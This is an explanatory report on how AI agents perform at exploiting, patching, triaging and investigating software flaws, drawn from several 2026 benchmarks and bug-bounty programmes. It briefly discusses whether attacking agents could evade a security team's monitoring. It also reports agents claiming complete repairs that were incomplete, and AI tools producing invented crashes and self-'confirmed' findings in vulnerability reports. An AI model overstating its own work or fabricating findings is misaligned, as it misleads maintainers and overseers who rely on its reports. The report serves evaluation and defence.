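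The simple arithmetic was too pessimistic mainly because an agent that fails to exploit a flaw can usually try again, and the extra tries make a long attack possible. But an agent that a defender notices may get no second try, because the defender can cut off the machine it is working from. If an attack had to pass three watched points with a 52% chance at each, and one alert ended it, it would succeed about 14% of the time even if the agent did everything else perfectly. Real monitoring is less strict, since an alert may wait for hours or get no answer. Zero Energy could not show how much difference a watching team would make. In Help Net Security, Haigh warns against taking the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

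## Are patches easier to write than attacks?

If the furniture company's security team notices an intruder, it can cut off the machine the intruder is using. But another intruder can still get in through the photo reader until someone repairs it.

A good patch stops the known attack, stops variants of that attack, and leaves the software working. A developer can easily check that the known attack fails by running it again, but variants are hard to check because nobody has a full list of them. Suppose the photo reader crashes on a file that gives the wrong width, and a developer adds a check on the width. The program now rejects that file and customers can still upload photographs, but a file with the wrong height may still crash it.

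*PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it compiles, stops the original attack and passes the tests, because such a patch may still be wrong. Expert reviewers can usually tell whether a patch repairs the cause of a flaw, but *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that expert review takes too much work for the number of flaws now waiting.

Human developers miss variants too. In 2016 the maintainers of plexus-utils, a library used to build Java software, patched a flaw that let an archive write files outside the intended folder. Their check stopped the reported attack but still accepted some locations outside the folder. The project did not close the gap until more than nine years later.

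### Attacking the patch

The plexus-utils case comes from *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, October 2026), which measured how often agents' patches leave gaps of this kind in tests on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. One agent wrote an attack, a second patched the program until the attack failed, and then the first attacked the patched program. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

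In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had stopped its original attack. A developer whose only security check was the original attack would have accepted all 41 patches. The true share of new attacks may be lower, because the researchers confirmed that each one worked but not that it differed from the original in substance. It is hard to predict how the figure would change with a stronger model, which might write better patches but would also be better at attacking them.

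Repeated attacks improved the final patches. The researchers tested the patches against hidden attacks that the developers' official fix stops. Patches written in a single pass stopped 78.1% of these attacks on average, and patches revised through rounds of attack stopped 84.7%. The cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09, and the two methods tied on 81 of the 101 flaws.

For 40 of the flaws, Iranmanesh and colleagues found an attack that worked even after the official fix. A benchmark that treats the official fix as the right answer can therefore give full marks to a patch with the same gap.

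### Attack and repair on the same flaws

A direct comparison needs the same agents to attack and patch the same flaws. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for several groups of flaws, and whether patches were easier to write than attacks varied by group.

The largest group contains 209 publicly known memory flaws. Agents received the same crash information whether they were writing an attack or a patch. An attack succeeded if it reproduced the observable signs of an exploit, and a patch succeeded if it applied, built and removed those signs.

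| System, October 2026 | Successful attacks (of 209) | Successful repairs (of 209) | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 | 178 | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 | 120 | −22.5 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 | 175 | +6.7 points |

Two of the three systems repaired fewer flaws than they attacked, even though a patch did not have to pass any test of the program's normal functions. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more flaws than it attacked, but the margin is small enough to be chance. It repaired only three fewer flaws than GPT-5.5 but attacked 40 fewer, so it did better at repair than attack because its attacks were weaker.

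The gap also depended on the type of flaw. In 20 cases, the program kept using memory it had already given up. Opus 4.7 attacked all 20 successfully and repaired 11 (55%). The gap was much smaller in the 113 cases where a program read outside its own memory. Opus 4.7 attacked 88 of those (78%) and repaired 69 (61%).

The attacks in this test were probably closer to a proof of concept than to a full exploit. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 96% of them, but completed only 13.4% of the full exploits in ExploitGym. Its 85% repair rate in this test is close to that of newer models in CyberGym-E2E when they had the crash to work from. The tests use different flaws, so the comparison is rough, but for memory errors, writing a patch seems harder than causing a crash and much easier than writing a full exploit.

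Another weakness of testing on public flaws is that a model may have seen the fix in its training data. Heldt and colleagues therefore built five private environments. Four use flaws that they investigated themselves, some of them unpatched at the time, and the fifth uses a constructed variant of a protocol. Seven systems had up to three hours per task and could earn partial credit. In these tests, a repair also had to keep the software working. The researchers do not name the software, so the environments have only code names.

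| Private environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| ENV-A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| ENV-B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| ENV-C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| ENV-D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| ENV-D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Attack scores were higher in three environments and repair scores in two. No system earned any credit for repair in ENV-C or ENV-D0, while some earned credit for attacks. However, a score of 0.33 on both tasks need not reflect equal skill, since each has its own marking scheme.

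The results by system show the same pattern as the 209 public flaws. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.04 and 0.22. No system averaged more than 0.32 for repair. Three of the seven systems scored higher for repair than for attack, and those three had the lowest attack scores, so an agent that looks better at defence on this measure may simply be poor at attack.

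Cryptography gave the opposite result. In both sets of cryptographic tasks, the six systems did better at repair than at attack, by 0.60 in one set and 0.20 in the other. On one group of tasks involving a broken or risky algorithm, they averaged 0.75 for repair and zero for attack. This is plausibly because a developer can often replace a weak algorithm with a standard one, while an attacker has to work out how to break it. Some of the tasks were based on public flaws, so familiarity may also have helped.

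### What location hints changed

Some agents in the private environments also received hints about where the flaw was in the source code. The hints raised average repair scores by 0.11 in ENV-A and ENV-B and by 0.19 in ENV-D1. Repair scores stayed at zero in ENV-C and ENV-D0 even with hints, so knowing where a flaw is does not help much if the agent can't work out a correct repair.

A separate experiment with GPT-6 Sol, run through OpenAI's access programme for security work, gave a similar result. Hints raised the repair score in one of nine pairs of runs and left it unchanged in the other eight. They raised the attack score in one of seven pairs, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in four. Across 15 matched pairs, repair scored slightly higher than attack, by 0.07. Leaving out one environment, ENV-A, reversed the order, with attack ahead by 0.17.

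The agents were poor judges of their own patches. In the runs that Heldt and colleagues sampled from the private environments, agents claimed a complete repair 12 times, and nine of those repairs received less than full marks. A structured instruction to review the work did better than a generic instruction in one of nine pairs and tied in the other eight.

### Exploits that remain after a patch

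Heldt and colleagues also looked for residual exploits, attacks that still work after a patch has stopped the original one. They examined 524 intervals in which the defending agent's code stayed the same and the original exploit had failed. In 92 of these (about 18%), another exploit succeeded.

This 18% is not the share of finished patches that are faulty, because some intervals cover code that the agent was still working on. Many intervals also come from the same sessions, so they are not independent. The 18% is not comparable with the 41% from Iranmanesh and colleagues, who had an agent search for a new attack after every patch.

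In a more demanding test, an attacking agent could read the defender's patch and respond to it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the source code. Some of these wins may not have been bypasses, because the defender also lost a round if its patch broke the build or the program's normal functions. The researchers reviewed the patches in detail in only five rounds, so the number of real bypasses is unknown. In one reviewed case, the defender stopped the original exploit, the attacker read the patch, and a later attack succeeded.

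The study's private tasks cover a handful of programs that the researchers chose because they knew them well, so the tasks can't show how agents would do on software in general. Heldt and colleagues also withheld the code and the attacks to protect software that still has the flaws, which limits how far outsiders can check the results. The evidence that stopping one exploit is not enough is stronger than the evidence that agents are generally better at attacking than at repairing.

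### Finding and fixing every vulnerable place

An attacker needs one vulnerable place in a program, while a defender must repair all of them. Suppose the furniture company's website has the same mistake on five pages. An attacking agent with a 50% chance of finding each one has a 97% chance of finding at least one. A defending agent with a 90% chance of finding and repairing each one has only a 59% chance of repairing all five. These figures assume that the pages are independent, but they show how a site can remain vulnerable even when the defending agent is better than the attacking one.

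*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the defender's side of this problem. Its 250 tasks span eight programming languages and cover 185 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of mistakes that make software vulnerable. Each task uses a real open-source project into which the researchers have put new flaws. The agent gets the code and a description of the system and the threats it faces, but is not told what kind of weakness to look for, where it is, or how many vulnerable places there are.

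To pass, the agent's patch must block the researchers' exploits for the injected flaws and keep the existing functions working. The agent has one hour and no internet access. The researchers checked that the published fix for the project's original flaw would fail, so an agent could not pass by remembering it. In November 2026 they reported scores for eleven agents, each of which tried every task four times.

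| Agent | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in four attempts | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

The other five agents succeeded in 45% to 55% of attempts. The first column is more realistic for a defender than the second, because a company with four different patches for the same program lacks the benchmark's hidden exploits and may not know which patch to keep. Opus 5.5 passed all four attempts on 132 tasks and had mixed results on another 66. GPT-6 Astra passed all four on 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44, so its results were more consistent, although its average was lower.

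DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was by far the cheapest, at four cents per attempt. A company could afford to run it on every code change, but more than two in five of its patches would fail, and someone would have to check each one.

The agents did best on cryptography and secrets, where GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5%, and on the integrity of software and data from outside suppliers, where it scored 77.8%. They did worst on authentication and the handling of requests from untrusted sources, where the best agent in each group scored just under 60%. Like missing access checks, these flaws often break rules that are not written in the code.

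CWE-bench does not compare repair with attack, because no agent had to write an exploit. It also doesn't show whether an agent that failed missed the flaw or repaired it badly. A refusal counts as a failure, so companies' safety filters may have lowered some scores. Even so, the best agents succeeded in about two-thirds of attempts to both find and fix a flaw. The researchers planted these flaws, perhaps in more noticeable places, so real ones may be harder to find.

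### The AI Cyber Challenge

Before these benchmarks, the largest public test of automatic repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source software for planted flaws and tried to repair them. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help.

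DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected results. The software contained 63 planted flaws, not the 70 DARPA first announced. The teams found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and about 80% of those found. In the 2024 semifinal, DARPA (2024) counted 22 flaws found and 15 patched, or about 68% of those found. By 2025, the contest's systems had become better at finding flaws and patched a larger share of the ones they found.

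The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and provided patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

These totals combine seven systems, so they are weak evidence of what any one of them could do. Engineering failures also lowered the number of patches. One team did well at proving flaws but scored few points for patches because of a bug in its submission system, and some other systems stopped working partway through. Zhang, Park and colleagues later gave Claude Code, running the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the proof that triggered each flaw and up to three attempts to repair it in each of three runs. It produced a correct patch for 33 of the 63 flaws in at least one run.

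The finding rate is also biased, because the organisers deliberately made many flaws in some of the C programs easy to find so they could test repair there. An ordinary tool that feeds programs malformed input could find 34 of the 63 flaws. The contest awarded up to six points for a patch and up to two for a proof, based on their usefulness to developers rather than their difficulty.

The organisers did test each patch against the proofs from all seven teams, so a patch that stopped only its own team's proof could fail. In later tests of simple patching agents, Zhang, Park and colleagues had two people review every patch that passed the automatic checks, and the review took two person-weeks.

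### Reported flaws, released patches and installed updates

After a maintainer releases a patch, attackers can still exploit the flaw against users who haven't installed it.

The most detailed counts come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners use Claude models to find flaws in widely used software. As of 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, about 6%. By 2 November the share had doubled to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. According to Anthropic, maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, or 71%. More reports had a reply but no known patch than had no reply at all.

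In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many reports were recent. Anthropic also misses some patches that projects release without an announcement. Finally, maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

By November, recent reporting explains less of the backlog, because the flaws reported before 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches had fixed those early flaws, they would cover less than 40% of them. Missed patches and reports that Anthropic later withdrew could change this figure, but probably not by enough to remove the backlog.

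Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a lone volunteer who received ten such reports at once and could handle only one at a time would finish the last patch after 20 weeks, nearly two months beyond the 90 days. An agent could write all ten patches in an afternoon, but the volunteer would still have to check them.

An outside count casts some doubt on Anthropic's numbers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's totals with its public list of individual flaws nearly five months into the project. The totals included 421 patched flaws, but the list showed only 202. Anthropic keeps some details private until the time allowed for repairs has passed, which may explain part of the difference. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat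 his comparison.

He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so some of the waiting reports may already be out of date. Others may be less urgent than Claude's ratings suggest. Among flaws that both sides had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer with little time has good reason to leave some of these until later.

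Repair goes much faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. Anthropic says that business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, its tool for scanning a company's own code. Anthropic sells the tool and does not say how many of those patches were correct, but the difference in speed is still large enough to suggest that delays in open-source projects come mainly from people and procedures. The fix rates for Big Sleep and Patch the Planet are consistent with this, since maintainers fixed a much larger share of the selected reports than of the bulk ones.

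None of these programmes has published how many users installed the patches. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project has a fix, and warns that this does not mean people have installed it. The furniture company may update its main shop within a day, though changing a live service has its own risks. Its forgotten test copy will keep the flaw until someone finds and updates it.

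## Can agents tell real threats from false alarms?

Suppose the furniture company gets two warnings on the same day. A stranger emails to say that a certain photograph crashes the website's photo reader, and the detection software flags a warehouse worker's account for logging in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. Someone has to decide whether each warning matters.

An agent can check the email by running a copy of the photo reader on the photograph. A test like this wouldn't settle the alert, because nobody doubts that the logins happened and the agent has to work out who made them. If the worker's mail program reconnects whenever the warehouse wifi drops, the logins are routine. If the worker left the company in March, they probably aren't. The same log entries could therefore be routine at one company and a real threat at another.

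### False reports of vulnerabilities

The most detailed public figures on false vulnerability reports come from curl, a data transfer program that runs in most phones, cars and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who reported flaws. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, more than 15% of the reports in earlier years were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the project received twice as many reports as in 2024, but fewer than 5% were real, so it learned of fewer vulnerabilities despite having twice as many reports to read.

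Some of the reports were made up. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a set of slides from October, goes through one that described a nonexistent function, a crash that never happened and an invented debugging session. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, a Linux news site, they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

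Other programmes had the same problem. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other organisations, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false or low-quality. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty, explaining that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

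By then curl's confirmed rate had recovered. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that it was back to 15 or 16%, although reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and almost all involved AI. Curl had stopped paying for reports, which removed the reason to send guesses, and the models had also improved. Google was still paying, so its trouble fits the first explanation. Stenberg's informal poll fits the second, since people from 27 other projects told him they saw the same trend. The two changes came too close together for curl's figures to separate their effects.

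### What a proof of concept can settle

Many programmes now ask for proof. In March 2026, according to CSO Online (2026), Google began to require stronger evidence for some categories of report, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz or a patch the project had already accepted. GitHub's *Raising the bar*, from May, requires a working proof of concept showing what an attacker would gain. Google's requirement did not prevent the October freeze, but this is weak evidence against asking for proof because the requirement covered only some categories.

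Curl provides a better test. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce it. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers initially judged that 41 of the 45 (91%) were real problems, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. The other 36 were ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs, and the change recommended in the last would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

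A proof of concept is good evidence that a program misbehaves, and an agent can rule out invented crashes by running it before sending a report. Someone still has to decide whether the misbehaviour could hurt anyone. Many recent reports to curl rely on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The 11% also partly reflects policy, because curl had raised its threshold for the lowest severity level.

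Earlier searches of curl, without reproducers, followed a similar pattern. In May, a third party ran Anthropic's Mythos model on the code and sent Stenberg five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reports that three were behaviours already described in curl's documentation, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, was amused by the word "confirmed" because the model itself had confirmed the findings. In June, the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the code for a week, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues, one of which curl was treating as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026.

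Judging a reported flaw, like judging an alert, can depend on local rules. GitHub gets many accurate reports of behavior that it doesn't consider its responsibility. For example, if a user downloads and runs a malicious project, GitHub holds that the user chose to trust the code. An agent can reproduce that attack and still be wrong to call it a flaw in GitHub.

Maintainers can't simply discard such reports, because the same scanner led an Anthropic researcher to one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, which Stenberg rated high severity. He praises the report, which included a complete working demonstration.

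Checking findings also costs far more than producing them. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, which sells application security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan. Contrast has an interest in making unfiltered scans look expensive, but half an hour is less than Stenberg's own estimate of hours to days per report. A proof of concept doesn't reveal duplicates either. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, on "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

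### Five ways to judge an alert

Small demonstrations make alert triage look easy. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an agent built on a Mistral model judged all six invented alerts correctly, while a set of fixed rules caught 75% of the real threats. With so few alerts, the rules must have missed just one threat.

ALERT-BENCH, from October 2026, is a much more serious test, in which the agent can search four days of company logs before it judges each alert. Tsegai and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on all 1,247 alerts in five setups that used the same search tools and differed only in how the model organised its work.

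The simplest approach made up to three searches and decided in one pass. The second used each result to choose the next search. The third ran three such investigations separately and took a majority vote. The fourth criticised and revised its own decision, and the fifth checked its work by writing and answering a list of questions. Tsegai and colleagues published some of the counts below, and the others follow from their published rates.

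| How the model worked | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Step by step | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Majority vote of three | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-criticism | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Every approach missed at least two in five attack alerts. The one-pass approach did best and used the fewest tokens, about 5,100 per alert, while the approach with checking questions did worst and used about 33,400. The approaches missed different attacks, so together the five caught 199 of the 225. But escalating every alert that any of them flagged would also send analysts 143 harmless ones.

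### When a search finds nothing

The agents often took a search that returned nothing as a sign that an alert was harmless. The step-by-step approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did.

Across the five approaches, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records at all. Of these, 211 (18%) were attacks, the same share as in the whole sample, so an alert with no supporting records was about as likely to be an attack as any other.

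For example, suppose an intruder scans the furniture company's website by requesting 1,000 pages that might exist, and one request sets off an alert. If the agent searches the logs only for that page's address, it finds nothing else and may miss the scan, because the intruder requested each page only once. It would find the other 999 requests by searching for the sender.

However, the agent's searches came up empty in only 211 of the 602 missed attacks, about a third. In the rest, it found some records and still dismissed the alert. Better searching might not have caught all 211 either, because some alerts may be hard in ways that lead to both empty searches and wrong verdicts.

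The agents also did not take more care before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. They made roughly the same number of searches in both cases, and four of the five approaches found fewer records before dismissing.

### Why a second look made things worse

Self-criticism changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. It mostly turned dismissals into escalations and raised the number of false alarms from 8 to 65. The checking questions corrected 25 decisions and made 132 wrong. They mostly led the agent to dismiss real attacks, and the number it caught fell from 121 to 67.

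After criticizing its own work, the agent changed its verdict 95 times, and in 74 of those cases it had only reread the same evidence. Tsegai and colleagues argue that a reviewer working in the same conversation inherits the original framing of the case. A developer reviewing a patch can run the program again to see whether it still crashes, but an agent reviewing its verdict on an alert has no such test and may reach the opposite verdict through reasoning alone.

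### AIDA, a harness with an opponent and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a harness that divides the investigation among four roles. The Strategist plans the searches and must commit to a verdict that cites its evidence. The Executor, an ordinary program with no language model, runs the searches and records those that found nothing separately from those that failed. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for mistakes and gaps. The Judge then decides or asks for another round of searches. It can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was thorough enough.

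In one example, similar to the warehouse worker's logins, an account had logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist was 95% confident that this was an attack. The Adversary replied that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, which was consistent with a mail program reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

With GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 harmless alerts. It caught 23 of the 26 attacks that all five earlier approaches missed. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the others, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

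The debate between the roles seems to explain less of this improvement than the design suggests. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist working without the Adversary or the Judge missed four of 54 attacks, the same number as the full system. Adding the other two roles cut false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as many tokens. Most of the gain in attacks caught must therefore come from the Strategist's instructions, the Executor's tidier records, or both. The instructions warn that an empty search doesn't clear an alert and that, for scans, the alert itself may be the only sign of an attack. This is good advice, but it closely describes the attacks in this test.

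Results also depend on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1's score with AIDA on the 300 alerts. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, caught only 9% of the attacks. Gemma4 31B caught them all, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. The study included no frontier model from 2026, so the best current agents may depend less on the harness.

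### A test made mostly of scans

Two detection rules, which fire when the web server rejects a request, produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 220 attacks with no false alarms, while AIDA caught 218 with 12 false alarms. Nobody could have known this in advance, and on a busy website ordinary customers also send requests that the server rejects. But it means the test seldom required AIDA to distinguish between similar alerts with different causes, which is the hard part.

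AIDA did worse when it had to tell attacks from similar harmless activity. It missed all three attack alerts for which the logs also contained a harmless entry that was identical except for its time and process number. It also missed one of the two alerts from the moment the intruder gained administrator rights, though two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

Tsegai and colleagues ran a second scenario with a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. Real attacks made up 6% of alerts, a lower share than in the first scenario. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two of 317 harmless ones. This is reassuring, but both scenarios come from the same family of simulated networks, and 20 attack alerts is a small sample. The researchers suggest giving agents the information a company's own analysts would use, such as staff roles and approved maintenance,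 but they did not test how much this would help. Finding intrusions that set off no alert is the job of threat hunting.

### One real attack in 13 escalations

About 95% of the alerts that AIDA escalated were real attacks, but that share would be lower if real attacks made up a smaller proportion of all alerts. Estimates of that proportion in real security operations centres vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025), another design for triage agents, cites research in which nearly 99% of alerts were false alarms and industry surveys in which 40 to 45% were.

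AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.17%. If a centre received 10,000 alerts and ten were real attacks, that rate would produce about 117 false escalations from the 9,990 harmless alerts. AIDA would also escalate nearly all of the ten real attacks, so about one escalation in 13 would be real. The table applies the same two error rates to three mixes of alerts.

| Real attacks among 10,000 alerts | Real attacks escalated | Harmless alerts escalated | Escalations that are real |
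|---|---|---|---|
| 1,804 (the ALERT-BENCH mix) | 1,748 | 96 | 95% |
| 100 | 97 | 116 | 45% |
| 10 | 10 | 117 | 8% |

The 1.17% rate is uncertain because it rests on only 12 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2%, which means that between one in 8 and one in 22 escalations would be a real attack. The rate could fall outside that range at a company with different ordinary activity.

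Even if only one in 13 escalations were a real threat, analysts would save a lot of time. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 127 escalations would take about 32 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all 10,000 alerts. But the escalations would be a poor basis for automatic containment, because 12 of every 13 machines or accounts the company shut off would not be compromised.

The Adversary and the Judge are also more useful when attacks are rare. Across the full sample, the Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of them false escalations. Without those corrections, AIDA would have escalated 43 harmless alerts instead of 12. The difference looks minor in a test where 18% of alerts are attacks. But if only ten in 10,000 alerts were attacks, analysts would receive about 420 false escalations without the corrections, and only about one escalation in 44 would be real.

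## Can agents work out what happened after a break-in?

An analyst who escalates an alert has decided only that something may be wrong. The investigation that follows has to be thorough, because if the furniture company resets one stolen password and misses a second, the intruder can come back.

Most of the evidence is in logs, the records that machines keep of logins, network connections and the programs they start. An investigator searches them with queries. Suppose the alert was for a login to the customer database at 2:14 in the morning. The first query shows that the login came from the web server and used a developer's account. A query on the web server's own logs shows that someone uploaded a photograph at 1:50, and that the photo reader then opened a command line, which it never normally does. Other queries look for the developer's account logging in to other machines and for large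 transfers out of the network. Each of these records could have an innocent explanation on its own. The investigator links them by shared details, such as an account name, an address or a time, to build a timeline of the intrusion.

An investigator uses each answer to decide what to query next, so much of the skill is knowing what to ask. The two main tests of agents on this work differ most in whether they give the agent the questions.

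### Thirty-one questions about two attacks

Splunk, a company whose software stores and searches logs, runs Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a contest for analysts. Its first version, which Splunk made public in 2017, covers two attacks on a fictional company. In one the attackers deface a website, and in the other they infect the company with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) turned the contest into a test for agents. To compare defence with attack, the researchers also ran many of the same models on 39 Cybench challenges, with the same harness but different tools. Most runs had a limit of $2.10 per question or challenge, which the agents did not know about. Each agent tried every question and challenge three times.

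On BOTS, an agent could search the Splunk logs freely and make a few calls to outside services, such as web search and domain ownership records. Each correct answer earned the contest's official points, up to 10,300 in total. A wrong answer revealed a hint, which reduced the points for a later correct answer.

This is a guided task because every question specifies which fact to look for. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agent also received the earlier questions and answers that the question built on. Kassianik and colleagues describe the setup as closer to following up a known case than to reconstructing an intrusion from nothing.

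Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 93.9% of the points. It scored 96.3% on the eight questions that came without earlier answers and 93.4% on the 23 that included them, so having those answers doesn't obviously explain its score. Those 23 may be harder, though, and some would make little sense without the earlier answers.

Opus 4.8 made between six and seven tool calls per question, at a cost of about 31 cents. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, made about 48 calls per question and scored 73.0%.

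### What a larger budget bought

Kassianik and colleagues measured the effect of spending by replaying each finished run and counting it as a failure if it had cost more than $0.80. This compares each run with the same run cut off at $0.80, so random variation between runs can't affect the difference.

| Model | Cybench, $0.80 limit | Cybench, full budget | BOTS, $0.80 limit | BOTS, full budget |
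|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack scores rise with spending and that investigation scores mostly do not. Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash fit this pattern, but GPT-5.5 gained more on BOTS, the investigation benchmark, than on Cybench, the attack benchmark. The Opus 4.8 result also supports the conclusion less strongly than its point gains suggest, because it had much less room to improve on BOTS. At $0.80 it had fewer than nine points left to gain there and gained 30% of them, while on Cybench it had 44 points left and gained 42%.

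DeepSeek V4 Flash gives better evidence, because it had 27 points to gain on BOTS and gained none. The researchers also reran it with the limit doubled to $4.20, and its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within chance. Their explanation is that extra money on a capture-the-flag task lets an agent recover from false starts, while on BOTS it often pays for more searches after the agent has missed the important field. An investigator who follows the wrong account still gets plausible records, with nothing in them to show that the account is wrong.

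### Refusals and remembered answers

The Cybench scores in this study can mislead for a different reason. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 117 of its attempts before it ran a tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused 106 attempts and solved the other 11. Kassianik and colleagues counted every refusal as a failure. That is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know what the product will do, but it makes the scores a poor measure of the models' skill.

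About two weeks later, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, Sol scored 87.2% on Cybench. Over roughly the same period, its BOTS score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models also lost 12 to 14 points on BOTS. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the drops to the verification, since OpenAI may have changed other things between the runs. The drops are about as large as Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5, so the order of the best models on BOTS means little.

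A more serious problem with BOTS is that its logs, questions and answers have been public for nine years, so the researchers asked six models the same questions without logs or tools.

| Model | No tools, question alone | No tools, earlier answers supplied | BOTS score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
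| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |

Three of the models earned at least half the points without seeing any evidence. They probably learned the answers in training, though the control doesn't prove this. A model may also sometimes guess a fact from the wording of a question. Opus 4.8's 93.9% is therefore weak evidence that it can investigate. Fable 5's result is much stronger evidence, because it scored 88.4% with the logs and at most 19.9% without them.

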